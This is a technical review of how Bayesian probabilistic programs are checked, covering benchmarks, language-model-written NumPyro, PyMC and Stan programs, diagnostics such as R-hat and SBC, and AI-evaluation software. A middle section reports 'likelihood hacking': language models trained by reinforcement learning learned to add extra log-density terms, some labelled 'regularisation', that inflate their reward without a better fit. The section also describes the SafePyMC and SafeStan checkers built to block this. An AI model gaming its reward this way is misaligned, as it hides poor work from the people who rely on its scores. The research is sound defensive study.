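In *Calibration, Not Compilation*, Jian Xu and colleagues measured how many mistakes automatic checks can find. They chose 20 modelling tasks from ten families, including regression, counts, survival times and time series. For each task they wrote a correct NumPyro program, a faulty one that still runs, and code to generate data. There are 14 types of fault, such as using a normal distribution for data with outliers. Ten random datasets per task gave 200 test cases.

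A program passes only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It runs, with R-hat below 1.05 and at most 15 divergent transitions.
- It passes posterior predictive checks on several summaries of the data.
- Its average log density on held-out data is no more than 0.15 below that of the correct program.

A posterior predictive check compares the real data with data simulated from the fitted model. The tester draws parameter values from the posterior, simulates a dataset of the same size as the real one, and computes a summary such as the largest value. After many repeats, the tester finds the share of simulated datasets whose summary is at least as large as the real data's. A share close to 0 or 1 means the model can't reproduce that feature of the data. Xu and colleagues fail a program if the share is below 1% or above 99%.

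Suppose the 100 trials were ten attempts at each of ten tasks, and all 3 failures were on one task. The model with a single failure rate has the posterior Beta(4, 98). About 8% of datasets simulated from it contain a task with 3 or more failures, so the model passes. If there had been 6 failures, all on one task, only 0.07% of simulated datasets would have contained a task with 6 or more, and the model would fail. The model would pass a check on the total number of failures in both cases, because it fits its failure rate to that total. A check can therefore detect a fault only if it uses a summary that the fault affects.

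Held-out density is the average log density that the fitted program gives to data it hasn't seen, and it doesn't need a well-chosen summary. No program can score higher on average than the true distribution. A gap of 0.15 between the correct program and another means that the correct one gives a typical held-out value a density about 16% higher. But an analyst seldom has a correct program to compare with.

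### Detection with and without a correct program

Xu and colleagues therefore also tested versions of the verdict that don't need one. One version substitutes the held-out density of a simple standard regression, and another uses the best density from a small library of standard models that the software fits automatically.

| Checks | Faulty programs detected | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
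| Unit tests | 0% | 0% |
| Simulation-based calibration (SBC) alone | 5% | 5% |
| Sampler diagnostics alone | 6% | 2% |
| Posterior predictive checks alone | 56% | 0% |
| Predictive checks, sampler diagnostics and SBC | 62% | 2% |
| The same, plus a simple regression for comparison | 68% | 2% |
| The same, plus a library of standard models | 78% | 2% |
| Predictive checks, sampler diagnostics and a correct program for comparison | 88% | 2% |

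Unit tests score 0% by design, because they check only that a program compiles, runs and returns finite numbers of the right shape, and every faulty program in the benchmark does all three. The property tests of Jarma and colleagues check more. Their over-dispersion test, for example, targets one of the faults in the benchmark.

Simulation-based calibration (SBC) on its own flagged faulty and correct programs equally often, because it tests a program only on data simulated from that program's assumptions. Predictive checks and sampler diagnostics reached 62% with or without SBC.

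SBC is still useful, because the errors in the benchmark are mostly wrong assumptions about the data. The failure-rate program with its likelihood line pasted twice would pass the full verdict, because it predicts a failure in 3.5% of new trials instead of 3.9%, which hardly changes the held-out density, and its simulated datasets look like the real one. SBC would detect the error, given enough datasets.

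The full verdict often missed two types of fault. It detected only 26% of errors in the link function, because the faulty programs often still matched the summaries. It detected 56% of programs that ignored changes in volatility over time. No predictive check can distinguish two programs that make the same predictions from different causal assumptions. The 2% false-alarm rate is also a lower bound, because Xu and colleagues left out mixture models and Bayesian neural networks, on which NUTS fails even when the program is correct.

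### Programs written from scratch

The researchers then gave nine language models neutral descriptions of nine tasks, without hints about the right distribution, and collected 45 programs from each model. Depending on the model, 74% to 100% of the programs ran, and 15% to 47% of those were misspecified, judged by comparison with a correct program. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest misspecification rate and GPT-4o-mini the highest.

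These rates are based on few programs. Claude's 15% is about 6 of 40 programs, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 29%. Several of the language models also have successors, so current rates may differ.

In a separate experiment, language models had up to three rounds to repair faulty programs. The experiment used four faults that a reader can't see in the code without looking at the data. When the only feedback was a warning that the statistical model might be misspecified, 36% of attempts succeeded. The success rate was 46% when the feedback described which feature of the data the program failed to reproduce, but only 27% when it reported that all unit tests had passed. This is probably because language models tend to leave a program unchanged when told that it passes every test.

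Each of these percentages is based on 228 attempts, and the harm from the unit-test message is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). The results for individual language models are much less certain because most are based on 12 attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired 9 of 12 programs without feedback and 3 of 12 with the message that the tests had passed. GPT-5.1 repaired 4 of 12 without feedback and 11 of 12 with the diagnostic description. All the attempts involve the same four faults, so the effect could differ for other faults.

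When programs that language models had written from scratch were misspecified, diagnostic feedback led to a repair in 84% of cases, pooled over seven of the nine models that wrote them. Review by another language model, which saw the code and a summary of the data, led to a repair in 71%.

### A higher score without a better fit

A density is a fair score only if the program reports real probabilities. Stan, PyMC and similar languages don't enforce this, because they let a program add any term to the log density. Experts use this to write custom priors and distributions. Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) show in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* that a language model can also use it to inflate its score, which they call likelihood hacking.

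Counting an observation twice is a simple example. Suppose a program has no unknowns and predicts that a measurement follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. If this is correct, the log density of a measurement averages 0.88. Pasting the observation line a second time squares the density, which doubles the average to 1.77. The program still makes the same prediction, so it fits no better, but the area under the squared density is 2.82, and a probability distribution must have an area of 1.

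For a normal distribution, double counting raises the average score only if the standard deviation is below about 0.24. With a standard deviation of 1, the average log density is −1.42, and doubling it lowers the score to −2.84. A change of units can therefore determine whether double counting raises the score.

Repeating the observation line never raises the score for counts, because their probabilities can't exceed 1. With a uniform prior, the correct failure-rate program gives each possible number of failures from 0 to 100 a marginal likelihood of 1/101, and these add up to 1. With the line repeated, they add up to only 0.09, and the log score for 3 failures falls from −4.6 to −6.5. A person might still repeat the line by accident, but training a language model on the score wouldn't encourage this error.

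The formal definition covers both cases. Let Z(y) be the marginal likelihood that a program reports for a dataset y. The program exhibits likelihood hacking if, for at least one setting of its inputs,

∫ Z(y) dy ≠ 1

where the integral runs over all possible datasets and becomes a sum when the data are discrete. The definition doesn't mention intent or a higher score. Karwowski and colleagues write that human scientists would never use such constructs, but the five gravitational-wave codes that raised the likelihood to a power also meet the definition.

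### What happened in training

Karwowski and colleagues trained a language model with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B, to write PyMC programs for the results of three coin flips. They used reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with high rewards more likely. The reward was the log marginal likelihood of the three flips. They did two training runs, of 29 and 28 steps, and the model wrote up to 800 programs at each step.

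Three flips have only eight possible results, so the researchers could add up Z(y) over all of them. A correct program can't score above 0, since the log of a probability is never positive. Some programs scored between 7 and the cap of 20. One added a constant of 9.21 to the log density, which multiplied the reported probability of every result by about 10,000. In others, the extra term was labelled "regularisation", which made it look like ordinary modelling practice.

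By the fifth training step, one of the eight programs sampled from each run failed to normalise. Over all of training, only 64 of 17,522 valid programs in the first run and 42 of 17,042 in the second scored above 0. PyMC's command for adding an arbitrary term, `pm.Potential`, appeared in 4.6% of valid programs in the first run and 3.6% in the second. For comparison, seven untrained language models produced exploits in 0.79% of 1,400 attempts.

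This comparison is rough because none of the seven models was the one the researchers trained, and a program can use `pm.Potential` without inflating its score. The trained model's instructions also listed `pm.Potential` among the allowed constructs. One exploit scoring 7.6 appeared in the first batch, so the model could produce such programs by chance before training had much effect.

A second experiment used a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to write Stan programs that fit a straight line. One exploit left out the likelihood and added the sum of squared errors to the log density, so a worse fit gave a higher score. It scored 1,842, while the average was about −3. One of the sample instructions contained a program that scores the data twice, which may have suggested some of the exploits. The share of hacked programs did not clearly rise during training, and the model's output narrowed to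 a few repeated programs, most of them correct. The two experiments show that training can produce exploits quickly, but neither shows hacked programs becoming dominant.

### A language that rules out the exploits

The researchers' remedy is a restricted language in which every program normalises. It has three rules:

1. The program must score each data point exactly once, and can't use its value for anything else before then.
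2. The program can't add arbitrary terms to the log density.
3. The program can't add two densities together. Weighted mixtures are allowed, because their weights add up to 1.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that the marginal likelihoods of any program in this language integrate to 1. Under the rules, the marginal likelihood splits into one factor per data point, which are the density of the first, the density of the second given the first, and so on. Each factor is a proper probability density, so integrating over the data points one at a time, starting from the last, gives 1 at every step.

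The theorem makes the score meaningful again. If a program normalises, its expected log score on new data equals a constant minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the program's, so the expected score can rise only if the predictions improve.

A program can obey all three rules and still be a poor model, for example by assuming a Poisson distribution for over-dispersed counts. Finding that fault takes a check against real data. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, as the proof for ProbCompCert does. For most models, software can only estimate the marginal likelihood, and a language model could learn to exploit errors in the estimate.

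### SafePyMC and SafeStan

Karwowski and colleagues built two checkers on these rules. SafePyMC inspects a PyMC model before inference and rejects arbitrary terms, custom densities, and observations that don't come from the supplied data. It rejected all 20 exploits in a selected set and accepted the one correct program tested, but one program is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. In a larger test on 37,339 valid programs, it rejected all 116 with positive scores. Python lets a program alter its own objects while it runs, so no such checker can be complete.

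SafeStan works inside the Stan compiler, where Stan's stricter syntax allows stronger guarantees. It would accept the original failure-rate program and reject the version with the pasted line. Most of the tests in earlier sections detect that line only through statistics computed over many simulated datasets.

The researchers also used a lighter version of SafeStan during training, after translating each PyMC program into Stan. It penalised eight of 4,800 programs over 12 steps, and five of those eight only mentioned `pm.Potential` in a comment. In another run, GPT-5.2 judged the programs and labelled 5 of 9,203 as likelihood hacking.

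The evidence that such gates reduce hacking during training is limited. In samples from six runs without a gate, 11 of 961 programs failed to normalise. In samples from three runs with a gate, none of 638 did, but only 218 of those programs came from runs with the SafeStan gate. At the ungated rate, a sample that size would contain no failures about 8% of the time. Karwowski and colleagues state in their conference abstract that SafeStan suppresses likelihood hacking under optimisation pressure. In their revised paper, they claim only that the checkers rejected every family of exploit they had found.

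The restrictions also exclude many legitimate models. The researchers asked a language model to translate 1,163 published Stan models into SafeStan, then ran the originals and translations to compare results. Of these, 315 needed no change and 406 needed small mechanical changes, together 62% of the total. The most common obstacle was an improper prior, which leaves the marginal likelihood undefined. Replacing such priors with wide proper ones and adding a built-in command for mixtures is projected to raise the share to 79.5%. The rest include many models of hidden states and censored data, whose likelihoods don't fit Stan's built-in distributions. These exclusions are a serious drawback for a trusted analyst, but a developer who trains a language model on the score has more reason to accept them.

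### Samplers from tested parts

In the systems above, the language model writes only the statistical model, and an established engine does the sampling. In *AI4BayesCode* (Zou, Jiang and Chen, 2026), an AI agent builds the sampler too. This extends the method to models that Stan handles poorly, such as those with discrete unknowns, but it exposes the user to the sampler faults that Stan's developers spent years finding.

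To limit that risk, the agent uses ready-made blocks that contain algorithms such as NUTS instead of writing the algorithms from scratch. It splits the model into groups of unknowns and assigns each group to a block. Most of the new code then defines the log density for each block.

Before the agent writes any code, the system asks the user to confirm the formulas, a diagram of how the quantities depend on each other, and a table of priors. After the code compiles, it goes through a checklist of 26 items. Some target silent errors described earlier, including a missing Jacobian, a parameter that the sampler never updates, and a gradient that disagrees with automatic differentiation. Finally, the system runs two chains on a simulated dataset and applies R-hat and posterior predictive checks. If the code fails at any stage, the agent revises it, up to five times by default.

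The final stage covers much less than SBC, because it uses one dataset instead of hundreds. For most models, the predictive check fails only if at least two summaries fall outside their 90% ranges, so a slightly wrong posterior would pass. Like SBC, the validation does not test whether the model suits the real data, which is what the verdict of Xu and colleagues mainly measures.

Zou and colleagues tested the system with Claude Opus 4.7 on 136 models, 120 of them from posteriordb, and the agent produced a sampler that passed validation for every model. They then ran each sampler on 100 simulated datasets and, for the 133 models with an existing implementation, compared its draws with the reference. The median R-hat between the two was at most 1.01 for all but one model, a difficult network-learning problem. This is good evidence against large errors, but smaller ones could remain, because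 two chains with an R-hat of 1.01 can still have means that differ by about a quarter of a posterior standard deviation.

To see what the validation contributed, the researchers generated 80 samplers for 16 of the models with the later checks switched off. When they applied the checks afterwards, 43 samplers passed the checklist, and 28 of those also passed the run on simulated data. Some of the other 52 may have had correct posteriors, because some checklist items concern speed or documentation, such as a rule that the code must explain in a comment why it uses Gibbs sampling. The researchers didn't compare the rejected samplers with reference draws, which would have shown how many were wrong.

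Zou and colleagues warn that a sampler can pass every check and still contain a silent error. They recommend the system for exploratory work. They advise users who need to confirm a result to check the sampler further and, if possible, repeat the analysis in an established probabilistic programming language.

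## Checking the result for the data in hand

An engine can pass simulation-based calibration (SBC) and still return a wrong posterior for a particular dataset. Suppose an engine fails completely on 1% of datasets and is exact on the rest. Its 90% intervals then contain the true value 89.1% of the time, and a tester needs about 10,000 simulated datasets to notice the shortfall. A developer deciding whether to deploy an AI system has one dataset and needs to know whether the engine fails on it.

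The shape of a posterior depends on the data. Säilynoja and colleagues point out that a correctly written program's posterior can be easy to sample for one dataset and very hard for another.

### What convergence diagnostics measure

R-hat compares several chains. Let N be the number of draws per chain, W the average variance inside the chains, and V the variance of the chains' means. Then

R-hat = √((N − 1)/N + V/W)

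Suppose four chains of 1,000 draws estimate a failure rate whose posterior standard deviation is 1.9 percentage points. Three chains have a mean of 3.9% and the fourth has a mean of 4.9%. The variance of the chain means (V) is then 0.25 and the average variance within chains (W) is about 3.6, so R-hat is 1.03. This is above the current threshold of 1.01 but below the older one of 1.1. In simulations, Vehtari and colleagues found that a threshold of 1.01 detects when one of four chains is off by a third of a standard deviation, while a threshold of 1.1 detects it only when the chain is off by a full standard deviation.

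The modern version splits each chain in half, which exposes a slow drift that all the chains share. It also replaces the draws with their ranks, so a few extreme values can't hide a difference between chains. It then repeats the calculation on each draw's distance from the median, to catch a chain with the right centre but the wrong spread. The software reports the larger of the two results.

Effective sample size discounts the draws for their dependence. If ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on are the correlations between draws one step apart, two steps apart and so on, then

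effective sample size = total draws ÷ (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ...))

If neighbouring draws have a correlation of 0.9 that fades geometrically with distance along the chain, 4,000 draws carry about as much information as 210 independent ones. Bulk effective sample size describes the centre of the posterior. Tail effective sample size is the smaller of the values for the 5th and 95th percentiles, which matter most when reading the endpoints of a 90% interval. The minimum of 400 comes from splitting each of four chains in half and requiring an effective sample size of 50 for each half, because R-hat is unreliable below that.

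A tail effective sample size of 400 still leaves a visible error in the ends of the interval. For 3 failures in 100 trials, the upper end is 7.5%, and Vehtari and colleagues' formula gives this figure a 90% Monte Carlo range of about 7.0% to 8.0% at that sample size. A developer whose limit is 7% would want more draws.

Hamiltonian samplers have two further diagnostics, divergent transitions and E-BFMI. In a funnel-shaped posterior, divergent transitions cluster where the group-level spread is small. E-BFMI measures whether the sampler's random pushes are strong enough to carry the chain into the tails. Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida give 0.3 as the usual lower limit for E-BFMI.

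### Clean diagnostics, wrong answers

R-hat can't detect a region that every chain has missed. Suppose a posterior has two separate peaks, and each of four independent chains has a 90% chance of settling on the first. All four miss the second peak 66% of the time, and R-hat is then close to 1. The missed peak could hold most of the probability, because where a chain settles depends partly on where it starts.

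If one chain does find the second peak, R-hat rises sharply and the effective sample size falls to about the number of peaks found. But pooling the chains then gives the second peak 25% of the draws, whatever its true share. *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations* (2020) notes that the true shares are hard to compute even when the chains have found every peak. Its method weights the chains by how well they predict, which gives useful forecasts but not the posterior.

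Effective sample size failed to reveal a wrong result in a test on the "eight schools" model. Vehtari and colleagues ran the version with a funnel for 400,000 iterations per chain, discarded the first half and kept every 200th draw. R-hat and effective sample size both looked fine, but the posterior mean was more than three standard deviations (presumably of simulation error) from the estimate given by the version without a funnel. All four chains had failed in the same way to explore the narrow part of the funnel, and thinning had removed the long runs of repeated values that would have shown them getting stuck. Divergent transitions and E-BFMI still indicated a problem. In a shorter run without thinning, the effective sample sizes for the spread between schools were 67 and 82, far too low to pass.

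Divergent transitions don't reveal a posterior that is smooth but wrong, which is usually the result when the compiler omits a Jacobian. Säilynoja and colleagues cite a case in which O'Brien and colleagues traced a distorted posterior to rounding and step errors in a differential equation solver. The diagnostics can't distinguish such a posterior from the correct one, because the error changes the target distribution. Divergences can also be false alarms, and they don't show the size or direction of the bias.

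### Warnings while the sampler runs

Analysts also have to notice the warnings and know what to do about them. *Online and Interactive Bayesian Inference Debugging* describes InferLog Holmes, a tool that displays the draws as PyMC produces them, checks the diagnostics continuously and suggests changes to the code. When the posterior has a funnel shape, the tool points to the line of code responsible and proposes a rewrite.

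Eighteen people with experience of probabilistic programming each tried to repair three faulty programs, the first without the tool and the other two with it.

| Program | Faults solved without the tool | Faults solved with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 67% | 92% |
| Signal detection | 6% | 69% |
| Eight schools | 6% | 75% |

People found a first fault within five minutes in 83% of attempts with the tool, compared with 6% of attempts without it. Some of this gain may come from practice, because the unaided task always came first. Only six people worked on each program unaided, and the difference for the regression could be due to chance. Most of the planted faults were kinds that diagnostics can detect, such as a bad step size or too short a warm-up. The study gives no evidence about a smooth but wrong posterior.

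### SBC around the fitted posterior

Säilynoja and colleagues' posterior SBC tests the engine on datasets close to the real one. For 3 failures in 100 trials, it works like this:

1. Fit the model to the real data and draw one value from the posterior, say a failure rate of 4.2%.
2. Simulate a new dataset from that value, say 5 failures in another 100 trials.
3. Fit the model again to the old and new data together, here 8 failures in 200 trials. A correct engine draws from Beta(9, 193).
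4. Record the rank of 4.2% among the new draws. With 99 draws, about 47 would fall below it.
5. Repeat several hundred times and compare the ranks with a uniform distribution.

The method is ordinary SBC with the fitted posterior in place of the prior. Bayes' theorem gives the same posterior whether the data arrive all at once or in two batches, so the value from step 1 and the draws from step 3 should have the same distribution given all the data.

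In the first of three case studies, the researchers wrote a model of 50 groups, with five observations each, in two mathematically equivalent ways. The centred version treats each group's mean as an unknown, while the non-centred version writes that mean as the overall mean plus a scaled standard normal variable. Ordinary SBC with 500 datasets found no problem with either version, so it gave an analyst no reason to prefer one over the other.

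Posterior SBC showed that the choice between the centred and non-centred versions depends on the data. When the groups differed greatly and the noise was small, the centred version passed and the non-centred one failed. When the groups were similar and the noise was large, the centred version often overestimated the differences between groups. Stan's warnings had already flagged the failing version in both cases, but posterior SBC also showed the direction of the bias.

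Ordinary SBC in effect raised a false alarm in the second study, which modelled the numbers of hares and lynxes trapped in Canada between 1900 and 1920. The ranks of the likelihood were uneven, so an analyst might have spent days trying to fix the computation, but posterior SBC found no problem near the real data. The wide priors had generated populations unlike any real ones, and the sampler worked poorly on them. These datasets were also slow to fit. Ordinary SBC took 6.5 hours for 250 datasets, while posterior SBC took 2.5 hours for 500.

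The third study used neural networks to approximate the posteriors of two models that combine people's decisions with measurements of brain activity. Both networks passed ordinary SBC, but posterior SBC on two real datasets found problems with both. The first network had a minor problem on one dataset. The second was badly miscalibrated on both datasets for one parameter, the average time people take to process what they see. This study is the strongest case for posterior SBC because neural approximations have no equivalent of R-hat.

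### Errors that stay consistent

Säilynoja and colleagues say that passing this check is necessary but not sufficient for correct inference. They consider it very unlikely that a biased engine would stay consistent as more data arrive, but some of the faults described in earlier sections produce this behavior.

The program with the missing Jacobian passes posterior SBC for every test quantity because its two fits agree with each other. Given 3 failures in 100 trials, it returns Beta(3, 97), which is the exact posterior for a different prior. After 5 more failures in another 100 trials, it returns Beta(8, 192), the exact posterior for that same prior. Posterior SBC also passes with any other mistake in the prior, and with an engine that always misses the same peak, since the engine behaves as if the prior ruled that peak out. Ordinary SBC can catch these errors because it draws its true values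 from the intended prior.

The program with the likelihood line pasted twice does fail this check. Its refit counts the new trials twice as well, and its 90% intervals contain the value from step 1 only about 82% of the time. Säilynoja and colleagues expect posterior SBC to reveal errors in a differential-equation solver too, though they don't test this. Revealing such errors would require simulating the new data with a more accurate solver than the one in the fitted program, because otherwise the simulator and the program would share the error.

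### How far an approximation is from the posterior

Variational inference and some neural methods provide a formula for the density of their approximation. An analyst can divide the correct posterior density by the approximate one at each draw. This importance ratio, like the ratio in MCMC, doesn't require the marginal likelihood. Weighting each draw by its ratio corrects the approximation, provided a few very large ratios don't dominate the result.

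Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, measure that danger with a number called k-hat. They fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the largest ratios (the top 190 or so out of 4,000). Its shape parameter, k, describes how heavy the tail is:

- Below 0.5, the ratios have a finite variance and the weighted average behaves normally.
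- Between 0.5 and 0.7, the variance is infinite, but smoothing the largest weights still gives usable estimates.
- Above 0.7, the estimates converge too slowly to trust.
- From 1 upwards, even the mean of the ratios is infinite.

The limit is now stricter when there are few draws. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) gives it as 1 − 1/log₁₀(S) for S draws, capped at 0.7. The limit is therefore 0.5 for 100 draws, 0.67 for 1,000, and 0.7 for about 2,200 or more.

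For normal distributions, k can be calculated exactly. If the approximation has the right centre but its standard deviation is a fraction s of the correct one, k is 1 − s². An approximation that is 10% too narrow has a k of 0.19 and passes comfortably. The earlier mean-field example, with two unknowns correlated at 0.9, has a k of 0.9 and fails.

A low k-hat therefore supports the weighted answer, but it doesn't show that the unweighted draws are accurate. In the example with a k-hat of 0.19, the unweighted 90% interval holds only 86% of the posterior. K-hat is also calculated only from the approximation's draws. If they miss a second, distant peak of equal size in the posterior, k-hat will still be about 0.2, and the weighted answer will omit half the probability. Analysts can't compute k-hat for a simulator whose likelihood has no formula, and people often use neural methods for such simulators.

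k-hat can also reveal solver errors that R-hat misses. *An importance sampling approach for reliable and efficient inference* (2022) fits the model with a fast, rough solver, then computes the ratios between the posterior densities under an accurate solver and the rough one. If k-hat is below 0.7, the weights can correct the fast result. The analyst then makes the accurate solver more precise still, to see whether k-hat settles down.

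### Bracketing the marginal likelihood

Bidirectional Monte Carlo, which Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015), in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, introduced, gives a numerical limit on how far a sampler's output is from the posterior. Its runs between the prior and the posterior pass through a series of distributions, each proportional to

prior × likelihood^β

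with β rising in small steps from 0 (the prior) to 1 (the posterior). The forward run starts from a prior draw. At each step it multiplies a running weight by the likelihood raised to the increase in β, then moves the draw with MCMC. The weight at the end equals the marginal likelihood on average. Most runs come out too low, though, and rare large values make up the difference, so the log of the weight tends to be an underestimate. The chance that it is too high by more than 5 is below 0.7%.

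The reverse run starts from an exact posterior draw, the value that generated the simulated data, and lowers β to 0. It tends to overestimate the log marginal likelihood. For 3 failures in 100 trials, the correct value is −4.62. If the forward run averaged −4.66 and the reverse run −4.59, the correct value would lie between them, and the gap would be 0.07.

Grosse, Ancha and Roy (2016) proved in *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo* that the expected gap is at least the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences, in both directions, between the sampler's output and the posterior. For two normal distributions of equal width, that sum is the squared distance between their means, measured in standard deviations. A gap of 0.07 therefore means their means differ by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. Unlike a low R-hat, a small gap rules out a large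 missed peak, because some of the exact draws would come from that peak.

The limit applies to draws from the forward run, not to draws from NUTS, and it holds only for simulated data. To connect it to a real dataset, Grosse and colleagues first estimate the model's top-level parameters from the real data, then simulate data from those parameters and check that the algorithm behaves similarly on both datasets. Because the last step is a comparison, the guarantee doesn't carry over to the real data. They built the method into Stan and WebPPL, a small probabilistic programming language that runs in a web browser.

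### Widening intervals that are too narrow

If an approximation is known to be miscalibrated and exact inference is too slow, an analyst can try to correct the approximation's intervals. Cai and colleagues base the correction on the measure Gelman suggested, the error of the posterior mean divided by the posterior standard deviation. If this measure has a standard deviation of 2.5 across simulated datasets instead of 1, they take the approximate posterior for the real data and move each draw to 2.5 times its original distance from the mean.

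They tried this on the overall mean in "eight schools", using variational inference on the version with a funnel. From 1,000 simulated datasets they got a factor of 2.48, and the stretched 90% intervals contained the true value 90.9% of the time. Doubling the width would not have been enough, because the approximate posteriors were also centred too high for some datasets and too low for others. Stretching can't re-centre them, so the intervals have to be wider than the correct ones to reach the right coverage.

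The method assumes that one stretching factor suits every dataset. Suppose the approximation is exact for half of all datasets and gives half the correct standard deviation for the rest. The factor that achieves 90% coverage on average is then 1.58. After stretching, the 90% intervals contain the true value 99% of the time in the first group and 81% in the second, so neither group is calibrated. The method also corrects one quantity at a time and doesn't repair the relationships between quantities.

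Drawing the true values from the posterior produces datasets close to the real one, but Cai and colleagues show that estimating the factor by refitting to these new datasets alone damages a correct posterior. In the normal model with an observation of 1, the correct posterior has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71, and the "correction" changes these to 0.75 and 0.61. Posterior SBC avoids this problem by including the real data in every refit, but it then checks a posterior based on twice as much data, so the size of any error it finds can't be used directly to correct the original interval.

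### One hierarchical model, check by check

The AI system in the earlier example failed 3 of 100 trials. It ran ten trials on each of ten tasks, and all 3 failures were on one task. The evaluator fits the model that gives each task its own failure rate and uses τ to measure how much the tasks differ. The developer will deploy the system only if the upper end of the 90% interval for a new task's failure rate is below 7%.

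The evaluator starts with the cheap checks and moves down the table only when the current one passes.

| Check | Problem found | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Divergent transitions in four chains | They cluster at small values of τ | Discard the run and rewrite the model in its non-centred form |
| R-hat for every unknown | Above 1.01, with chains in separate regions | Don't pool the chains. Look for a coding mistake or a second peak |
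| Bulk and tail effective sample size | Below 400 | Run the chains for longer |
| Monte Carlo range for the upper end | The range includes 7% | Run for longer until it doesn't |
| Ordinary SBC, including the likelihood | Uneven ranks | Look for a mistake in the prior, the code or the engine. If the cause is extreme datasets from a wide prior, continue |
| Posterior SBC with 500 refits | Draws too low or too narrow | Don't accept an upper end below 7% from this engine |
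| Posterior SBC with 500 refits | Draws too high | An upper end below 7% is probably safe. Otherwise, use a better sampler |
| Largest number of failures on one task, compared with simulated data | The model almost never produces a 3 | Change the model and start again |

If each fit takes a minute, posterior SBC takes about eight hours on one processor or ten minutes on 50. The measured coverage of a 90% interval has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, so the evaluator would probably notice coverage of 85% but not 88%. A team that used variational inference to save time would compute k-hat first and switch to NUTS if k-hat was above the limit.

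Suppose every check passes and the upper end is 15%. This would be unsurprising, since the system failed 30% of the trials on one of the ten tasks. The developer should not deploy the system on this evidence. The evaluator needs to test more tasks, because more draws would only make the 15% figure more precise, and more trials on the same ten tasks would reveal little about how much other tasks differ.

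## How reliable the estimates in AI evaluations and risk models are

Some AI evaluators already use hierarchical models like the one for the ten tasks. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes software for fitting them, released by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. Risk modellers have less data, because none exists on attacks that use future AI systems, so *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) combines experts' estimates by simulation. Both papers give intervals and describe checks on parts of the work, but neither reports simulation-based calibration (SBC).

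### A hierarchical model of benchmark scores

The simplest model in HiBayES describes one AI system's scores in several domains, such as coding and reasoning:

```
correct answers in domain j ~ Binomial(questions in domain j, p_j)
log-odds of p_j             ~ Normal(μ, σ)
```

Here μ is the average across domains and σ measures how much the domains differ. The engine estimates both along with the scores, so each domain's estimate also draws on the others. Suppose μ corresponds to a score of 60% and σ is 0.5. A system that answers 9 of 10 questions correctly in a new domain gets an estimate of about 70%, because ten questions are weak evidence. If it answers 900 of 1,000 correctly, the estimate is about 89%.

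Larger models add levels for subdomains, tasks and AI systems. HiBayES fits them with the NUTS sampler in NumPyro, using four chains, 2,000 warm-up steps and 2,000 to 4,000 draws. HiBayES's *Statistical Models* lists six built-in models and explains how users can add their own in a few lines of Python. Both the built-in models and the ones users write therefore need tests.

### From evaluation logs to an interval

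HiBayES reads evaluation logs, turns each attempt into a row of data, filters the rows, fits the model and draws the plots. The table shows which checks the paper or the software's documentation describes at each step.

| Step | A possible silent error | Checks described |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the logs | The filter removes attempts that have no score | The model code confirms that the columns it needs exist |
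| Prior and model code | The prior rules out plausible scores | A plot of data simulated from the prior, for the user to approve |
| Sampling | All the chains miss a region | R-hat, effective sample size, divergences and E-BFMI |
| Fit to the real data | The model assumes too little variation between tasks | A posterior predictive plot, and comparison with other models |
| Correctness of the posterior | The likelihood counts each answer twice | None |
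| Conclusion from the intervals | A wide interval passes for evidence of equality | None |

Filtering comes before any of the statistical checks. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60 attempts, fails in 30 and runs out of time in 10, and the log records no score for the timeouts. The success rate is 60% if timeouts count as failures and 67% if the filter drops them. Simulation-based calibration (SBC) would not detect the dropped timeouts, because it simulates only the data that remain after filtering.

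HiBayES's default convergence checks are mostly strict. According to its *Checkers* page, they require an R-hat below 1.01, an effective sample size above 1,000 and no divergent transitions. The E-BFMI limit of 0.2 is looser than usual. Users can change all of these limits, and the sample configuration in HiBayES's *Getting Started* allows five divergences and turns off the step in which the user approves the prior. According to the same page, the package is still in development and "bugs are expected".

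Luettgau and colleagues show trace plots of the chains for their first example but report no R-hat values, effective sample sizes or divergence counts in the text. They use simulated data only to illustrate how to compare two intervals. They don't report a test in which the software recovers known values, and the package's built-in checks don't include simulation-based calibration (SBC).

### Comparing the intervals with a textbook formula

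Outsiders can roughly check the paper's results on its large benchmarks. With more than 1,000 questions, a hierarchical model barely changes a domain's score, so the model's 95% interval should nearly match the ordinary one, which is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The table's last column gives the interval the model would produce if it counted every answer twice, as the program with the pasted line does.

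| Benchmark | Questions | Published 95% interval | Ordinary 95% interval | With answers counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1,257 | 44–49% | 44–50% | 45–49% |
| Reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6,768 | 83–85% | 83–85% | 83–85% |
| DS-1000 (coding), weaker system | 1,000 | 34–40% | 34–40% | 35–39% |
| DS-1000 (coding), stronger system | 1,000 | 47–53% | 47–53% | 48–52% |

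The published intervals match those from the ordinary formula to within a percentage point. The two DS-1000 rows are good evidence that this model does not count the answers twice. Such a comparison can't test the software on small samples, where the ordinary formula fails and evaluators most need HiBayES.

The match also undermines Luettgau and colleagues' argument that conventional error bars are much narrower than the paper's intervals and could make evaluators overconfident. Their plots compare 95% intervals with bars of one standard error, which cover only about 68%. At the same confidence level, the difference in the table disappears.

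The two methods do differ on overall performance. Pooling all the questions gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 78%, mainly because there are five times as many reasoning questions as coding ones. HiBayES gives the midpoint between the two domains, about 65%. A simple average of the two domain scores would give the same figure, so the gap comes from how the domains are weighted. Luettgau and colleagues mention using a simple average but say it would not give a reliable standard error.

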